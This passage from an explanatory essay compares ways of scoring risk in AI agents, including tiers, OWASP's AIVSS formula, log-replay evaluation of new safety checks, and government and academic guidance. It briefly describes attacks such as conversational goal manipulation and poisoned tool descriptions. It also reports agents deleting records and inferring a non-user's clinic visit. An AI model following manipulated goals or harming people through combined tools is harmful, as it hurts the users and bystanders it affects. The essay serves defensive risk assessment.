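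Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is too strict and argue that flagging dangers early leads to better products. That may be true for a product still in design, but it is less helpful to a security team deciding which of its 50 connected assistants, all in Tier 3, to examine first. The twelve separate scores are more useful for that decision than the tier.

The scores depend heavily on judgement. If an assessor treats a note about Dana's sick leave as regulated health data, even the read-only assistant with an in-house ledger becomes high-risk. Liu and colleagues score payment agents 1 for action authority in their table, although their rubric assigns 3 to full authority to execute transactions. That score puts payment agents in Tier 2, below the advisory system that makes no payments. A score of 3 would move them to Tier 3.

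### Scoring a flaw by the agent around it

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores individual flaws rather than whole agents. It starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale for software vulnerabilities, and adds points for what the agent could do with the flaw. In OWASP's example, a database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

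The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- power over external tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- changing identities
- interaction with other agents
- self-modification

For tools, read-only access scores 0, tightly limited write access 0.5, and broad access to powerful tools 1. The formula is:

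uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the ten factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is therefore 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the final score to 7.1, in the "high" band.

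Without mitigations, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would score 6.3 in that assistant. OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the agent, restricting its tools, memory or autonomy will help more than repairing the flaw. But the formula narrows the differences between flaws' scores. Every flaw in that assistant would score between 6.3 and 10, which makes it harder to decide which to repair first.

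The mitigation factor has an even larger effect. A flaw with strong safeguards can score at most 6.7 (10 × 0.67), and the high band starts at 7.0, so it cannot rate above medium even if a failure of those safeguards would be disastrous. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that reflects the designers' consensus and will need adjustment as companies report results. Weighting the ten factors equally is also a judgement, which means, for instance, that control through ordinary language adds as much as the ability to act without approval.

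None of the ten factors concerns reversibility, so the formula doesn't directly distinguish between an assistant that deletes records permanently and one that moves them to a recycle bin. The formula also requires a software flaw to score, and there may have been none when the assistant misread "archive" and deleted the worker's records.

### What old logs show about a change

An assessment goes out of date when an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment at that point, and OWASP gives similar advice. The company may already have months of logs by then, and *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much can be learned from them about a change before it takes effect. The paper mainly considers stricter safety checks and new models, but its reasoning also applies to new permissions.

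Their method replays each recorded task under the new rule, up to the first point where the old and new rules would lead to different actions. There are three possible results:

- If the rules never differ, the log already shows what would happen.
- If the new rule stops the task, the company has to decide how to count a stopped task. The log must also show whether any harm came before the stop.
- If the agent would continue in a different way, the log can't show the outcome. The company needs similar recorded cases, new test runs or a worst-case estimate.

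Zhao and colleagues tested this with an agent in an isolated command-line environment. They considered two safety checks that would refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 tasks whether either check was acceptable, because the log contained no examples of what the agent did after a refusal. They then reran only the tasks that each check would have blocked, starting from saved copies of the environment. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many agent calls.

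When the log recorded that harm had occurred but not at which step, the upper limit on harm that the researchers could certify rose to as much as 2.5 times its previous level.

The expenses assistant's log from its read-only period contains no payments, so no number of successful lookups would show how it would use payment rights. The employer would need to run trial payments in a test account. Removing a permission is easier to assess from old records, provided that the assistant stops when it would have used that permission.

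The method also assumes that everything outside the declared change stays the same. If the plug-in's provider rewrites a tool's description without notice, the assistant may choose different actions, in which case the old logs no longer represent its behavior.

### Official and academic guidance on third-party tools

IMDA's model framework for agents gives organisations guidance instead of a score. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, the framework calls on organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of actions that could go wrong. The framework also applies to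 organisations that use an agent built by another company. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 IMDA updated the framework with practices and case studies on third-party agents.

An employer following this guidance would decide whether the assistant needs payment rights before connecting the plug-in, and would choose which payments require approval. The employer controls both decisions but has little control over what the provider later does with the tool.

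The same limit appears in the companion report to Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors helped prepare. The first of the companion report's ten principles for managing agents is least privilege, meaning that an agent gets only the access it needs. Others include traceable identity, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. The executive summary describes practices for agentic supply chains as an area of ongoing research. It also spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, because none of them can make an agent safe alone.

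UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management profile in February 2026. As PPC Land (2026) describes it, the profile has six levels of autonomy, from direct human control to full autonomy, and recommends emergency shutdown and detailed activity logs for the top two levels. It applies least privilege to tools and warns that access to outside email, calendar and payment services gives attackers more ways in.

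The Berkeley profile also advises companies that buy agents to write agent-specific safeguards into their purchasing terms and to require sellers to disclose how autonomous a product is. An employer could do the same with a plug-in provider, for example by requiring notice before a tool's description changes. This would help a large customer more than a worker who connects a free plug-in on her own.

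### New tools, undone actions and combinations

Classifying agents by capability works well when products change quickly. If a new expenses plug-in appears, an assessor can check whether it reads, writes or pays, and reuse the risks and controls already on file for those capabilities. The approach also captures differences that a list of harms leaves out. For example, two products may both carry the risk of lost records, but TrustX can give them different scores if only one lets the user restore what the assistant deleted.

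Classifying agents by capability works less well when a tool's behaviour changes but its capabilities don't. In the test case with the changed description, the plug-in could receive files both before and after the change. An employer that reassesses its assistants only when somebody adds a tool or a permission would have no reason to look again. Khoo and colleagues' register includes poisoned tools, so a team would know about the danger in general, but it would still need a way to notice the change.

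A more basic problem is that harmless capabilities can cause harm in combination. When the assistant revealed Dana's clinic visit, each lookup was harmless on its own. Khoo and colleagues say that residual risk, the risk that remains after a team has applied its controls, often comes from interactions between capabilities. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile warns that an agent's risk can exceed the sum of its functions' risks. OWASP also tells assessors to consider how tools and agents interact, but its formula has no factor for harmless tools that become harmful together.

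TrustX comes closest to covering the clinic disclosure. Its "aggregation risk" dimension gives a 3 when harm can come from inference, so an assistant with access to the calendar and the receipts would be high-risk. But the score doesn't show which combination is dangerous, and an assistant with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, more than anyone is likely to check by hand. TrustX would also probably give the disclosure the lowest score for blast radius, which measures how far harm spreads, because only one person was hurt. That dimension has no place to record that the person never used the assistant.

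A capability profile can't fully replace a list of harms. It can show that the assistant can join private records and send a report, but the assessor still has to ask who that might harm. Khoo and colleagues partly address this by including impacts in every risk, although their safety category focuses on the assistant's users.

There is very little evidence about how well these schemes work in practice. Khoo and colleagues say that their framework has had no empirical evaluation. Liu and colleagues base their illustrative scores on typical products and acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently. OWASP's ten examples show how to do the calculation, but the project scored these scenarios itself. Zhao and colleagues compared their predictions with live runs, but they tested decisions about safety checks, which doesn't validate the other schemes' categories or weights.

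A basic test would measure how often independent assessors agree when they score the same agents. Testing whether high-scoring agents cause more harm would be much harder, because public records such as the Agent Incident Registry rarely describe what an agent had permission to do.
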